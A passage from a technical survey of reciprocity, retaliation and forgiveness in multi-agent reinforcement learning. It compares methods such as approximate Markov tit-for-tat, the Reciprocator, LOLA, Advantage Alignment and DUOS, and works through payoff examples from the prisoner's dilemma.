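One of the first agents of this kind uses approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Individual actions in a Markov game aren't labelled "cooperate" or "defect", so they train two policies in advance by having the agent play against a copy of itself. The copies learn a cooperative policy when each is rewarded with the sum of both players' rewards, and a defecting policy when each receives only its own.

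During play, the agent begins with the cooperative policy and checks each of its partner's actions against it. It calculates a debit,

D = Q(the partner's actual action) − Q(the action under the cooperative policy),

where Q is the return the partner can expect if both players follow the cooperative policies from then on. The agent adds up the debits. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps, then clears the total and goes back to cooperating. It uses simulations to choose k so that the punishment takes more from the partner than α times its gains, where α is a number above 1.

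In the running example, a partner that defects on a cooperator gains 2 compared with mutual cooperation, so its debit is 2. Without discounting, each round of mutual defection then reduces its payoff by 2. The total reduction has to exceed 2α, so one round of punishment is never enough, but two rounds are enough if α is below 2. Afterwards the agent cooperates again even if its partner defected throughout the punishment, whereas a tit-for-tat agent would wait for the partner to cooperate first.

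Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, without noise, even a partner that knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating. The proof requires that the partner's loss from a permanent switch to mutual defection be greater than its largest one-step gain divided by the discount factor. In the running example, this condition is 2/(1 − γ) > 2/γ, or γ > 0.5, which is essentially the grim trigger threshold.

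The debit measures the partner's gain, not the agent's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma the two occur together, but in other games a partner could harm the agent while also lowering its own payoff. The partner's debit would then be negative, and this credit would offset later exploitation. An agent in such a game would need to track its own losses separately.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method on Coins, a game in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins of two colours. A player scores 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The table compares four strategies. Grim retaliates permanently, switching to the defecting policy as soon as the partner's action differs from the expected one.

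| Strategy | Average score against itself | Change in score against a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| **Always defect** | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| **Grim** | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat was the only strategy that gave its partner a higher reward for cooperating than for defecting. Grim did as badly as constant defection because it treated every unexpected action as a betrayal, and two cooperative players can easily take different routes to the same coin. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat avoids this problem because its debit is close to zero when a different route leads to an equally good result. It also worked when agents had to learn from raw pixels in a version of the video game Pong, where scoring a point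 added 1 to the scorer's reward and subtracted 2 from the opponent's.

A selfish learner that trained against this agent in Coins learned to cooperate, while one that trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. The agent can therefore teach a partner to cooperate as well as defend itself.

The method requires the agent to have a simulator of the game and to know its partner's rewards. The theory also assumes that all cooperative policies are interchangeable and divide the rewards in the same way. If there are several good ways to share the work, the agent might punish a partner for following a different one. Lerer and Peysakhovich let the designer choose what counts as cooperation, and suggest inequity aversion as an alternative to maximising the total reward.

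### Matching a partner's niceness

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, dispensed with the two fixed policies. Their agents, called imitators, learn alongside an ordinary selfish learner and receive an extra reward for treating it as it treats them. A network estimates the niceness of each of the partner's actions as

n = Q − V.

V is the return the imitator can expect given the partner's current situation, and Q is the return it can expect once it also knows the partner's action. In the running example, suppose the imitator cooperates and its partner cooperates 80% of the time. If we count only the current round, V is 2.4, so the partner's cooperation has a niceness of 0.6 and its defection has a niceness of −2.4. The status quo here is the partner's usual behaviour.

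The imitator keeps a total of each side's niceness, which fades over time so that it gradually forgets old offences. Its extra reward is proportional to

−(own total − partner's total)².

If the partner's total is −2.4 and the imitator's is 0, the penalty is 5.76. A hostile act that takes the imitator's total to −1.4 reduces the penalty to 1, and one that takes it to −2.4 removes the penalty. Any further hostility brings the penalty back, so the imitator has a reason to keep its retaliation proportionate. But the penalty also applies when the imitator is nicer than its partner, so this reward gives it no reason to return to cooperation first.

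Imitators never see their partner's rewards. An imitator estimates its own niceness by running its actions through the network it trained on its partner's actions. This works only if both players have the same options and payoffs. The estimates also become unreliable when an imitator does something its partner rarely does, so Eccles and colleagues added a penalty for behaving very differently from the partner.

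In Coins, the network gave picking up the wrong colour an average niceness of −0.35 and other actions close to zero. It also gave negative scores to moves towards the wrong coin. Pairs containing an imitator outperformed pairs of selfish learners but did not reach the almost perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues think tit-for-tat does better because switching between two distinct policies gives a partner a clearer signal to learn from.

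Their method is better suited to games where cooperation is a matter of degree or involves several players. In Cleanup, for example, the group does best if some agents clean while others eat, so there is no single cooperative policy for everyone to follow. When one selfish learner played with four imitators, it regularly led them to clear the waste, and the group got far more reward than five selfish agents. The researchers then replaced the imitators with copies of the trained selfish learner and let them all keep learning. Cleaning and rewards soon fell, which suggests that the selfish learner had cooperated only because of how the imitators responded.

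In Harvest, groups with imitators at first depleted the apples as selfish groups do, but later learned to hold back. Groups of five selfish agents collected their apples, on average, only a tenth of the way through an episode, whereas perfectly even harvesting would put that average at the halfway point.

### The Reciprocator's two-way account

The Reciprocator, which Zhou and colleagues designed, also compares actions with usual behaviour, but it measures harm to the partner directly and allows each side to settle its account. It starts from value influence, the effect of one player's action on the other's expected return:

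influence = (the other's expected return given both actions) − (the other's expected return if the first player had acted as usual).

The second term is a counterfactual baseline. To calculate it, the Reciprocator keeps the affected player's action fixed and averages over what the acting player usually does. Each Reciprocator then maintains an influence balance B with its partner:

new B = old B + (partner's influence on the agent) − (agent's influence on the partner).

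A negative balance means that the partner has done the agent more harm than it has received in return. Subtracting the agent's own influence lets retaliation pay off the balance, which would otherwise motivate punishment indefinitely. The intrinsic reward, an extra reward on top of the game's own payoffs, is

R = old B × (agent's influence on the partner).

The product of the two numbers is positive when they have the same sign, so an agent earns a reward for harming a partner that has been harmful or helping one that has been helpful.

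Suppose an agent in the running example cooperates with a partner who usually cooperates 80% of the time. The agent expects a payoff of 2.4 in the current round. The partner defects and the agent receives 0, so the partner's influence is −2.4. If the balance was zero, it is now −2.4. If the agent's reply lowers the partner's payoff by 1 compared with what the partner would usually have received, the agent earns an intrinsic reward of (−2.4) × (−1) = 2.4. Leaving aside the partner's move in that round, the balance rises to −2.4 − (−1) = −1.4, so the agent has a weaker incentive to retaliate again.

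The same calculation can produce tit-for-tat if we include the partner's next move. Suppose the agent cooperates 90% of the time, and it retaliates in a round where its partner has resumed cooperating. The partner expected 2.7 and receives 0, while the agent receives 5 instead of the 4.2 it would have expected. The balance becomes −2.4 + 0.8 + 2.7 = 1.1. In the following round, cooperating with a cooperator has an influence of 0.3 and earns an intrinsic reward of 0.33, while defecting earns −2.97. This difference of 3.3 outweighs the 2 points the agent could gain by defecting, so it goes back to cooperating.

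This reward has the common form of a fairness-weighted loss. The baseline for the agent's influence doesn't depend on its current action, so maximising its influence is the same as minimising its partner's payoff loss. If the designer multiplies the intrinsic reward by c, the weight on the partner's loss is

w = cB.

Zhou and colleagues set c to 5 in their prisoner's dilemma experiments. At that setting, any balance above about 0.13 gives a weight above 2/3, enough to make an agent cooperate with a cooperator in one round of the running example. But the weight has no upper or lower limit. A reply that lowers the partner's payoff by 4 instead of 1 would earn 9.6 and leave the balance at +1.6. The Reciprocator therefore has an incentive to retaliate more than proportionately and then make amends, whereas an imitator is penalised for overshooting.

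### Why the baseline changes slowly

Zhou and colleagues estimate a partner's usual behaviour from a store of past episodes, so that the partner can't quickly make defection the new norm. Suppose the store holds five equally weighted episodes, and a partner that used to cooperate 80% of the time starts defecting every time. After one episode, the estimated cooperation rate falls to 64%, so a cooperating agent still expects a payoff of 1.92 and counts each defection as a loss of 1.92. The expected payoff reaches zero only after five episodes. A partner that reforms benefits from the same delay, because its cooperation counts as a gain until the baseline rises to match it.

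Updating the baseline slowly also makes learning more stable. The baseline depends on both players' policies, so if it changed with every policy adjustment, the reward would keep changing while the agent learned. Holding the baseline fixed between updates lets the designers use an ordinary policy-gradient method.

### How the Reciprocator performed

Zhou and colleagues ran a round-robin in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The opponents included a naive learner, which treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, and three methods designed to influence how their partners learn, including LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues. For comparison, the last column gives the naive learner's result against the same opponents.

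| Opponent | Reciprocator's average | Opponent's average | Naive learner's average against this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| **LOLA** | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 |
| **M-MAML** | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.28 |
| **M-FOS** | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 |
| **Reciprocator** | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator achieved near-complete cooperation with every opponent. M-FOS did slightly better than the Reciprocator in their match, but it had already trained on thousands of parallel runs.

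When Zhou and colleagues estimated payoffs from sampled rounds instead of calculating them exactly, the Reciprocator's cooperation with a naive learner rose and fell in cycles. They attribute this to the measure of surprise, which compares behaviour only with what is usual. Once the naive learner cooperates predictably, its cooperation no longer counts as a positive influence, so the intrinsic reward fades and the Reciprocator begins to exploit its partner. The harm it does then makes the intrinsic reward negative, the naive learner starts to defect more often, and the Reciprocator returns to cooperation.

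In Coins, a Reciprocator taught a naive learner to prefer coins of its own colour. M-FOS instead kept the naive learner's score down by reaching the coins first. Pairs of Reciprocators earned about 8 points each per 32 steps, whereas Foerster and colleagues had reported about 2 for a version of LOLA that has to model its opponent.

A later comparison was less favourable to the Reciprocator. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They scaled the scores in each game from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator scored 0.159, barely above the naive learner's 0.150. It came first in chicken but last in both Coins and stag hunt, in which two players do best by coordinating on a risky joint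 project. These scores exclude matches between copies of the same method. The Reciprocator ranked second overall in those matches, so it was much better at cooperating with itself than at playing against a range of other methods.

Lee and colleagues could reproduce the Reciprocator's earlier prisoner's dilemma results with its released code, but not with the formula in the paper. The formula still states the idea clearly, but the supporting evidence comes from code that differs from the formula in some way.

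### Capping retaliation

The Reciprocator's weight grows in proportion to the balance, so a very large harm could make it sacrifice almost anything to retaliate. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, avoid this kind of escalation by passing the partner's behaviour through a bounded function,

φ(x) = tanh(κx).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that lies between −1 and 1, and κ controls how quickly the response approaches those limits. The response is nearly proportional for small deviations but levels off for large ones. If κ is 1, an x of −0.1 gives about −0.1, an x of −2.4 gives −0.98, and an x of −24 gives almost exactly −1.

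A designer could apply this function to the Reciprocator's balance and use the result as w. The agent would then never give up more than 1 point to take 1 point from its partner, however much harm the partner had done. The cap limits the exchange rate in each round but not the total punishment, so a hostile agent could still punish for a long time.

Pant and Yu apply the function to behaviour instead of payoffs. Their x is the partner's current level of cooperation minus its average over the last few periods. They scale the response by how much the agent depends on and trusts its partner. If a partner that has always cooperated starts defecting permanently, x is −1 in the first period. With a five-period memory, it shrinks to −0.8 in the next period and reaches zero in the sixth, when the agent treats constant defection as normal. Pant and Yu regard this adaptability as an advantage, since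 conditions may change for everyone, but it also means that a partner can escape the agent's negative response by continuing to defect. They show that after an isolated defection, cooperation returns to normal within one to two memory lengths.

The way the utility function combines its parts also causes problems. Trust multiplies both rewards and punishments, so this factor makes an agent retaliate less against partners it distrusts. The reciprocity term depends on the partner's current action but not on the agent's own, so it can't affect which action is best in that period. Multiplying the bounded response by the partner's payoff, as in the capped Reciprocator, would give the agent a reason to act on that response.

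In Pant and Yu's simulations, the model produced punishment in all 15,625 parameter settings and forgiveness in 87.9% of them. When scored against the history of Apple's App Store, it matched 43 of 51 features. However, Pant and Yu did not train a neural agent with the model, so there is no evidence yet about how a learner would respond to such a cap.

### Learning through reputation

A defection can also have consequences when the victim never meets the defector again but other agents hear about it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that take turns as donors and recipients. A donor chooses how much to give, and the recipient then sends a signal about the donor that future partners see. Each unit given costs the donor c and benefits the recipient by a larger amount b.

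The difficulty for a learner is to connect its donation with the rewards that eventually come back to it. A donation changes the recipient's signal, which changes the donor's reputation, which changes how much later partners give. Suppose that giving one more unit raises the total that the agent later receives by m units. Giving is then worthwhile if

bm > c.

This is the same condition that Wolfe and Plotkin found for direct reciprocity, except that m includes every path through the population's opinions. To find m, the method multiplies the effects along each path and adds the products. An ordinary neural-network training program can do this by backpropagation, which works backwards from the rewards to the choices that influenced them.

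The agent can't observe how its partners make decisions, so it trains private models of them on public actions and signals. It then holds the models fixed, improves its own policy against them, and repeats the process with new data. The agent has no intrinsic reward for fairness or reciprocity.

In one experiment, the agent had to learn both how much to give and what to signal. It played with one partner that always defected and another that gave more when both players had good reputations. It earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, while standard reinforcement learners learned to give almost nothing to anyone. When each pair met only once, so that reputation was the only link between encounters, the agent's payoff fell to 79%. It still adjusted its donations to its partner's reputation, but it sent the same signal about everyone.

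All the other agents in these experiments followed fixed rules. Lin and colleagues therefore show that a learning agent can fit into a population that already rewards good conduct, but they don't show that a population of learners would create one. The agent behaves well only when it has an incentive to. In a prisoner's dilemma with partners who judged one another by reputation, it learned to exploit some partners in good standing to get the payoff of 5.

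### Opponent shaping

An agent can learn to reciprocate without any measure of harm if it anticipates how its partner will learn. This approach, called opponent shaping, began with the method of Foerster and colleagues, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies' parameters, a naive learner tries to increase its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adds its partner's predicted next learning step, Δθ₂, and tries to increase

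V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) divides the resulting update into the direct effect of the agent's policy on its return, which a naive learner also follows, and the effect that passes through the partner's learning. The second part can favour reciprocity. If the agent is more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates, the partner's next learning step will be towards cooperation, which benefits the agent. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised when LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat.

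LOLA requires its partner's policy, payoffs and learning rule, or estimates of them. Later methods relax these requirements. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) treats a series of matches as one long game in which each move is a choice of policy for the next match. It doesn't need a model of the partner's learning rule, but it has to train against partners that can be repeatedly reset to their starting point.

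Another successor comes close to the Reciprocator's formula by a different route. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume only that the partner tries to maximise its return and tends to choose actions it expects to do well with. They express the update in terms of advantages. A player's advantage is the amount by which its expected return, after both players act, exceeds what it expected beforehand. To the agent's own advantage, the method adds

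βγ × (the agent's discounted past advantages) × (the partner's current advantage),

where β sets the strength of the term. If things have been going well for the agent, this favours actions that benefit its partner, and if they have been going badly, it favours actions that harm the partner.

In the running example, a cooperator that expected 2.4 and received 0 has an advantage of −2.4, counting only that round. If γ is 0.9, this contributes −2.16 to the past total one round later, so the term puts a weight of −1.94β on the partner's advantage. The weight halves about every six and a half rounds. The agent's grievance fades with time, whereas the Reciprocator reduces its grievance by retaliating. The agent also responds to gains and losses from any source, including its own choices, while the Reciprocator tries to isolate what its partner did.

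Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update also contains products of the two players' advantages. A self-interested agent that tries to influence a learner can therefore end up with something like a fairness weight without being designed to be fair. They also show that their extra term vanishes when both players are in a Nash equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so the method can steer learners away from it but cannot by itself move them out once they reach it.

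Advantage Alignment agents learned a policy resembling tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Duque and colleagues also tested them in a seven-player harvesting game in which five copies of the agent shared the apples with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a specially trained exploiter scores 1, their best agent scored 1.63 and the strongest alternative 0.94. In a bargaining game, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with one another but let selfish agents exploit them, while Advantage Alignment agents avoided being exploited.

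### Opponent shaping in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently extended opponent shaping to language models. Piche and colleagues added an Advantage Alignment term that kept a Qwen model cooperating in their experiments. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment to investment decisions, summing the terms for all the other players. Weis and colleagues removed the need to assume a particular learning rule, because their agents adapt to one another during the game.

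Shaping does not always lead to cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the first study of shaping between language-model agents. In some games the shapers guided their partners to outcomes that benefited both, but in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma they steered them towards outcomes that maximised the shapers' own payoffs. M-FOS behaved similarly against a naive learner in Zhou and colleagues' round-robin, averaging −0.65 while the learner averaged −1.88.

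DUOS, the method that won Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, exploited a naive learner but cooperated with a copy of itself. It uses a network trained in advance to update the agent's policy. After each match of 20 rounds, the network uses the agent's record of the match to adjust the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. During the tournament, the network's only inputs are the actions, the agent's own payoffs and its own policy. By the end of 50 matches between DUOS and a naive learner, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Two copies of DUOS eventually cooperated with each other in 99.8% of rounds.

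DUOS made the naive learner cooperate by changing its own policy over time. When the researchers had DUOS use its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Inspecting the final policy alone would therefore not show how DUOS exploited the learner.

The field is less settled than individual results suggest. Lee and colleagues excluded Advantage Alignment and a related method from their tournament because they could not reproduce the published results. DUOS came third of five in Coins, where the rule it discovered was almost identical to ordinary selfish learning. A method that shapes opponents in the simple prisoner's dilemma may therefore not do so in a richer game.

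### Baselines and information

The methods differ in what they measure, what they compare it with and how much they need to know during play or learning.

| Method | What it measures | Baseline | What it must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** | Partner's gain | Partner's expected return under the cooperative policy | Partner's actions and rewards; also needs a simulator |
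| **Niceness matching** | Each side's niceness, judged by its effect on the imitator's return | Partner's usual behaviour | Partner's situation and actions, and its own rewards |
| **Reciprocator** | Each side's effect on the other's return | Each side's usual behaviour | The full state and both players' actions and rewards |
| **Bounded response** | Partner's level of cooperation | Partner's recent average | Partner's actions |
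| **Reciprocity gradient** | Effect of its own actions and signals on its later rewards | None | Public actions and signals |
| **LOLA** | Effect of its policy on the partner's next learning step | None | Partner's payoffs and learning rule, and its policy or a model of it |
| **M-FOS** | Its own return over many matches | None | Both policies in simple games; the state and both players' rewards in Coins |
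| **Advantage Alignment** | The agent's past advantages and the partner's current one | Each player's expected return | Both players' actions and rewards |
| **DUOS** | Its own return over many matches | None | Actions and its own payoffs |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat is the only method here whose baseline is a fixed standard of cooperation, so its designer must define cooperation in advance. Baselines that follow usual behaviour don't need this definition, but a persistent defector can gradually lower them.

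In the methods without a baseline, agents retaliate when doing so improves their own expected return, not because a defection is a wrong that calls for a response. They may therefore cooperate with a partner that can retaliate and exploit one that can't. A designer who wants restraint towards weaker partners has to add it to the objective. The Reciprocator's account provides some restraint, because harming a partner that has done no harm raises the balance and makes further exploitation less rewarding.

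Methods that depend on the partner's rewards would be hard to use between agents with different owners, who may have no reason to disclose those rewards. Niceness matching avoids this problem by assuming that what hurts one player would hurt the other. This holds in the symmetric prisoner's dilemma but could fail badly between a buyer and a seller, for example. Eccles and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would learn from experience which actions are harmful, as their imitators do, but respond by switching clearly between policies, as approximate Markov tit-for-tat does. Such an agent would still have to decide how long to punish before switching back.

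## How much to punish and when to forgive

An agent has to punish for long enough to give its partner a reason to cooperate, but punishing for too long can turn a single mistake into lasting mutual retaliation.

### Retaliation spirals

After a single accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, which lowers their average payoff in the running example from 3 to 2.5 a round.

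The spiral lasts until another accident interrupts it. If each move has a 1% chance of being reversed, this takes about 50 rounds on average, and the accident is as likely to leave the players in mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Mutual defection also lasts until the next accident. Over a long game all four outcomes become equally common, and each player averages

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25,

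as Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, point out. The players would do just as well by tossing coins. A lower error rate delays this result but doesn't change the long-run average, which fits the finding of Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

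Grim trigger does even worse, because a single accident ends cooperation for good and the average falls towards 1. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) prove that no unforgiving strategy is robust when players are very patient and mistakes are rare. They call a strategy robust if it can repel invasions of some fixed size, whatever mixture of other strategies the invaders use.

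### The shortest effective punishment

One remedy is to punish for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation whatever happened in the meantime, as approximate Markov tit-for-tat does. In the running example, each round of mutual defection lowers a defector's payoff by 2, as much as it gained by defecting, so a punishment of n rounds deters the defection if

γ + γ² + … + γⁿ ≥ 1.

With one round of punishment, the condition is γ ≥ 1, so it deters only a player who doesn't discount the future at all. With two rounds, the condition is γ + γ² ≥ 1, which holds when γ is at least 0.62. Three rounds lower the threshold to 0.54, and even permanent punishment lowers it only to 0.5.

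Extending a punishment beyond the first few rounds therefore adds little deterrence, but it makes accidents much more damaging. With a 1% error rate, two players average about 2.91 if they punish for two rounds and about 2.66 if they punish for ten.

A fixed punishment also avoids a problem with tit-for-tat, under which a patient victim would do better to let a defection pass. This is because, while both players are defecting, neither can gain by cooperating alone, and doing so would not end the punishment sooner.

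### Generous tit-for-tat

Another remedy is to forgive at random. Generous tit-for-tat always repays cooperation but answers a defection with cooperation some of the time. The documentation of EGTtools, a software library for evolutionary game theory, gives the probability of forgiving as

p = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)},

where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. In the running example this is the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2, so the player can forgive up to one defection in three.

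Each term rules out one way of exploiting the player. A partner who defects once gains 2 and then faces retaliation with probability 1 − p, which lowers its next payoff by 3. The defection is unprofitable if 3(1 − p) ≥ 2, or p ≤ 1/3. A partner who always defects averages 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is no better than mutual cooperation if p ≤ 1/2.

This calculation ignores discounting. With a discount factor of γ, the first limit becomes 1 − 2/(3γ), so the player can forgive only about 26% of defections at γ = 0.9 and none at γ = 2/3. The limit also falls as the temptation to defect rises. Without discounting, raising the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 5.5 halves the limit to one defection in six. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly concludes that, when players take turns, partners can exploit forgiveness if cooperation is not valuable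 enough.

When two generous players each forgive one defection in three, an accidental defection leads to two retaliatory defections on average. With a 1% error rate, each player averages about 2.97 points per round.

Boerlijst and colleagues show that a slightly more forgiving player can leave its partner with no incentive to cooperate. One such strategy forgives one defection in three after being exploited, but two in three after mutual defection. Every partner averages exactly 3 against this strategy, however it behaves. If the partner always defects, the forgiving player averages 0.5.

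### Contrite tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat spirals into repeated retaliation because each player treats a deserved punishment as a new offence. Contrite tit-for-tat corrects this by tracking whether each player is in good or bad standing. A player who cooperates has good standing. A player who defects gets bad standing unless it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. Contrite tit-for-tat defects only in that case.

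A player who defects by accident falls into bad standing. In the next round, the offender cooperates and the victim defects without losing good standing. Both players then resume cooperation. The offender receives 5 and then 0, while the victim receives 0 and then 5. With a 1% error rate, each player averages about 2.98 per round in the long run.

Each player also has a selfish reason to play its part if it is patient enough. The victim gets 5 by punishing and faces no retaliation. The offender could defect again and receive 1 instead of 0, but that would postpone its return to mutual cooperation, so it prefers to accept the punishment if γ is above 1/3. Deterring a deliberate defection takes more patience, with γ at least 2/3, as in ordinary tit-for-tat.

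Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which populations began with constant defection and new strategies kept appearing at random. The temptation payoff was 5.5, and the other payoffs were as in the running example. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 simulations, and Remorse or something similar took over in the other 21. Remorse cooperates only after mutual cooperation or when it is in bad standing itself, so it needs an extra round of mutual defection to recover from an accident. With a temptation payoff of 5, contrite tit-for-tat was again the most common outcome.

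Contrite tit-for-tat fails when the players disagree about who is at fault. If one player mistakenly believes that the other defected, it retaliates and thinks this is justified, while the other sees the retaliation as unprovoked. They then take turns defecting, as ordinary tit-for-tat players do, and average 2.5. A neural network that falsely detects defections would cause the same problem. Pavlov recovers from such mistakes, but according to Boerlijst and colleagues' analysis, it is not evolutionarily stable at the payoffs of the running example, because its single round of mutual defection is too weak a deterrent.

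The best remedy for noise also depends on the other players. According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generous tit-for-tat is highly effective against players who have not adapted to noise, while contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation even more quickly among players who have adapted.

### Limited retaliation before a deadline

In some interactions, only the final actions count. Bidders in an online auction can revise their bids until it closes, and traders can change their orders before a stock market opens. Economists model these situations as revision games, in which chances to revise arrive at random and the players receive their payoffs at the deadline.

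*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strategy of limited retaliation for revision games. The players follow a cooperative plan. If either player departs from it with time t left before the deadline, both defect for a period of kt, where k is between 0 and 1, and then return to the plan. If k is 0.25, a deviation 40 minutes before the deadline leads to 10 minutes of retaliation, and one 4 minutes before it leads to 1 minute.

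The running example shows how long the retaliation needs to be. Let chances to revise arrive at an average rate of λ per minute, and suppose the plan calls for cooperation throughout the retaliation period. A defector gains 2 only if no further chance arises, which has a probability of e^(−λt). It loses 2 if the last chance falls within the retaliation period, which has a probability of e^(−λ(1−k)t) − e^(−λt). The retaliation deters defection if the second probability is at least as large as the first, which means

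λkt ≥ ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

If players can revise every ten minutes on average, the retaliation has to last about seven minutes. With k at 0.25, this is possible only while at least 28 minutes remain, so full cooperation becomes harder to enforce as the deadline approaches. In the games Hao and colleagues study, players can cooperate to different degrees, and the plans start with full cooperation and gradually become less cooperative.

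Before the work of Hao and colleagues, the known strategies for revision games all followed the pattern of grim trigger. They found limited retaliation considerably more robust in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma and of competition between two firms.

### Forgiveness as a change in weight

A designer can express all these rules through the weight w on the partner's payoff loss. In a single round of the running example, an agent with a weight of 0.7 always cooperates and one with a weight of 0 always defects. The table shows how each rule changes the weight, how two players using the rule fare with a 1% error rate, and how patient a partner must be for the rule to deter defection.

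| Rule | Weight after a defection | Average payoff | Lowest γ for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0 in the next round | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| **Grim trigger** | 0 for ever | Falls towards 1 | 0.5 |
| **Two-round retaliation** | 0 for two rounds, then 0.7 | 2.91 | 0.62 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat (p = 1/3)** | 0 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0.7 | 2.97 | 1 |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | 0 until the partner cooperates, unless the agent provoked the defection | 2.98 | 0.67 |

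Retaliating for two rounds is equivalent to capping the partner's total loss at 2, measured against mutual cooperation. A partner who has just defected has a loss of −2, which is a gain of 2. One round of mutual defection brings the total to 0, and a second brings it to 2. An agent that restores the weight when the total reaches 0 only cancels the partner's gain, which is too little to deter anyone who discounts the future.

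Generous tit-for-tat resets the weight at random. In contrite tit-for-tat, the weight depends on a debt that the offender clears by accepting one defection. The Reciprocator's influence balance is similar, but it also tracks the size of the debt.

If the weight recovers gradually, it passes through the range between the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3, where the agent would exploit a partner who was trying to make amends and yield to one who was still defecting. A designer can avoid this by letting a separate grievance score decay and switching the weight from 0 to 0.7 when the score falls low enough.

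### Repair or deterrence

None of these rules needs a negative weight in the running example. An agent needs one only to punish in a single encounter when doing so lowers its own payoff, and people disagree about whether anyone should build such an agent.

An online essay, *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, argues that an agent should look for ways to repair harm and prevent it from happening again, but never for ways to hurt the offender, even as a deterrent. The prohibition follows AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's principle that an agent should consider how much someone might be hurt only to avoid hurting them. The essay models the agent's response on two legal remedies. Restitution applies when one party has profited at another's expense, and damages apply when one party has caused another a loss. For example, someone who gains $100,000 by imposing a $20,000 loss might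 owe $60,000, which covers the loss and half of the remaining $80,000.

Compensation alone can deter defection. In the running example, a defector gets 5 and its victim loses 3 compared with mutual cooperation. If the defector has to pay the victim 3, it keeps only 2, which is less than it would have had by cooperating. Defection reduces the players' total payoff, so a defector that fully compensates its victim cannot gain from defecting.

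This argument depends on catching the defector. If the chance of detection is d, the defector's average payoff is 5 − 3d, and compensation deters it only if d is at least 2/3. If the victim detects only one defection in five, compensation has to be at least 10 to deter defection, which is more than three times the victim's loss.

A critic commenting on the essay argued that if thieves are rarely caught, the punishment for a caught thief must cover all the thefts that such a thief has committed on average. The critic also objected that some harms can't be repaired and that many offenders can't afford to pay.

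The objection about detection is compatible with restitution up to a point. If only one defection in five is detected, the five together cause a loss of 15, so a payment of 10 would still be compensation if it were divided among all the victims. The essay's proposal that everyone carry liability insurance would help when offenders can't pay.

According to the essay, no payment can make up for destroying an irreplaceable work of art, but the offender should still do its best to repair the damage. An agent that punishes until the offender has fully compensated for the harm would never stop when the harm is irreparable, so it would also need a cap on punishment.

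Another commenter suggested a compromise: the agent tries to prevent a recurrence, and may do so in a way that hurts the offender, but never counts the hurt as a benefit. In the common form, this is a patient agent whose weight is never negative. It will give up 2 to punish someone if it expects to save more than 2 later. Its threats are weaker near the end of a relationship, when it has little left to protect. An agent with a sufficiently negative weight would still punish then, but it would also give up some of its own payoff to hurt a partner who had defected by accident or could not change. In long relationships where mistakes are common, the compromise seems safer.

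### How people respond to noisy defections

People become more tolerant when they know accidents happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. A player who cooperated gave up some points to give the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as many. In the main versions, each move had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed, and players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had.

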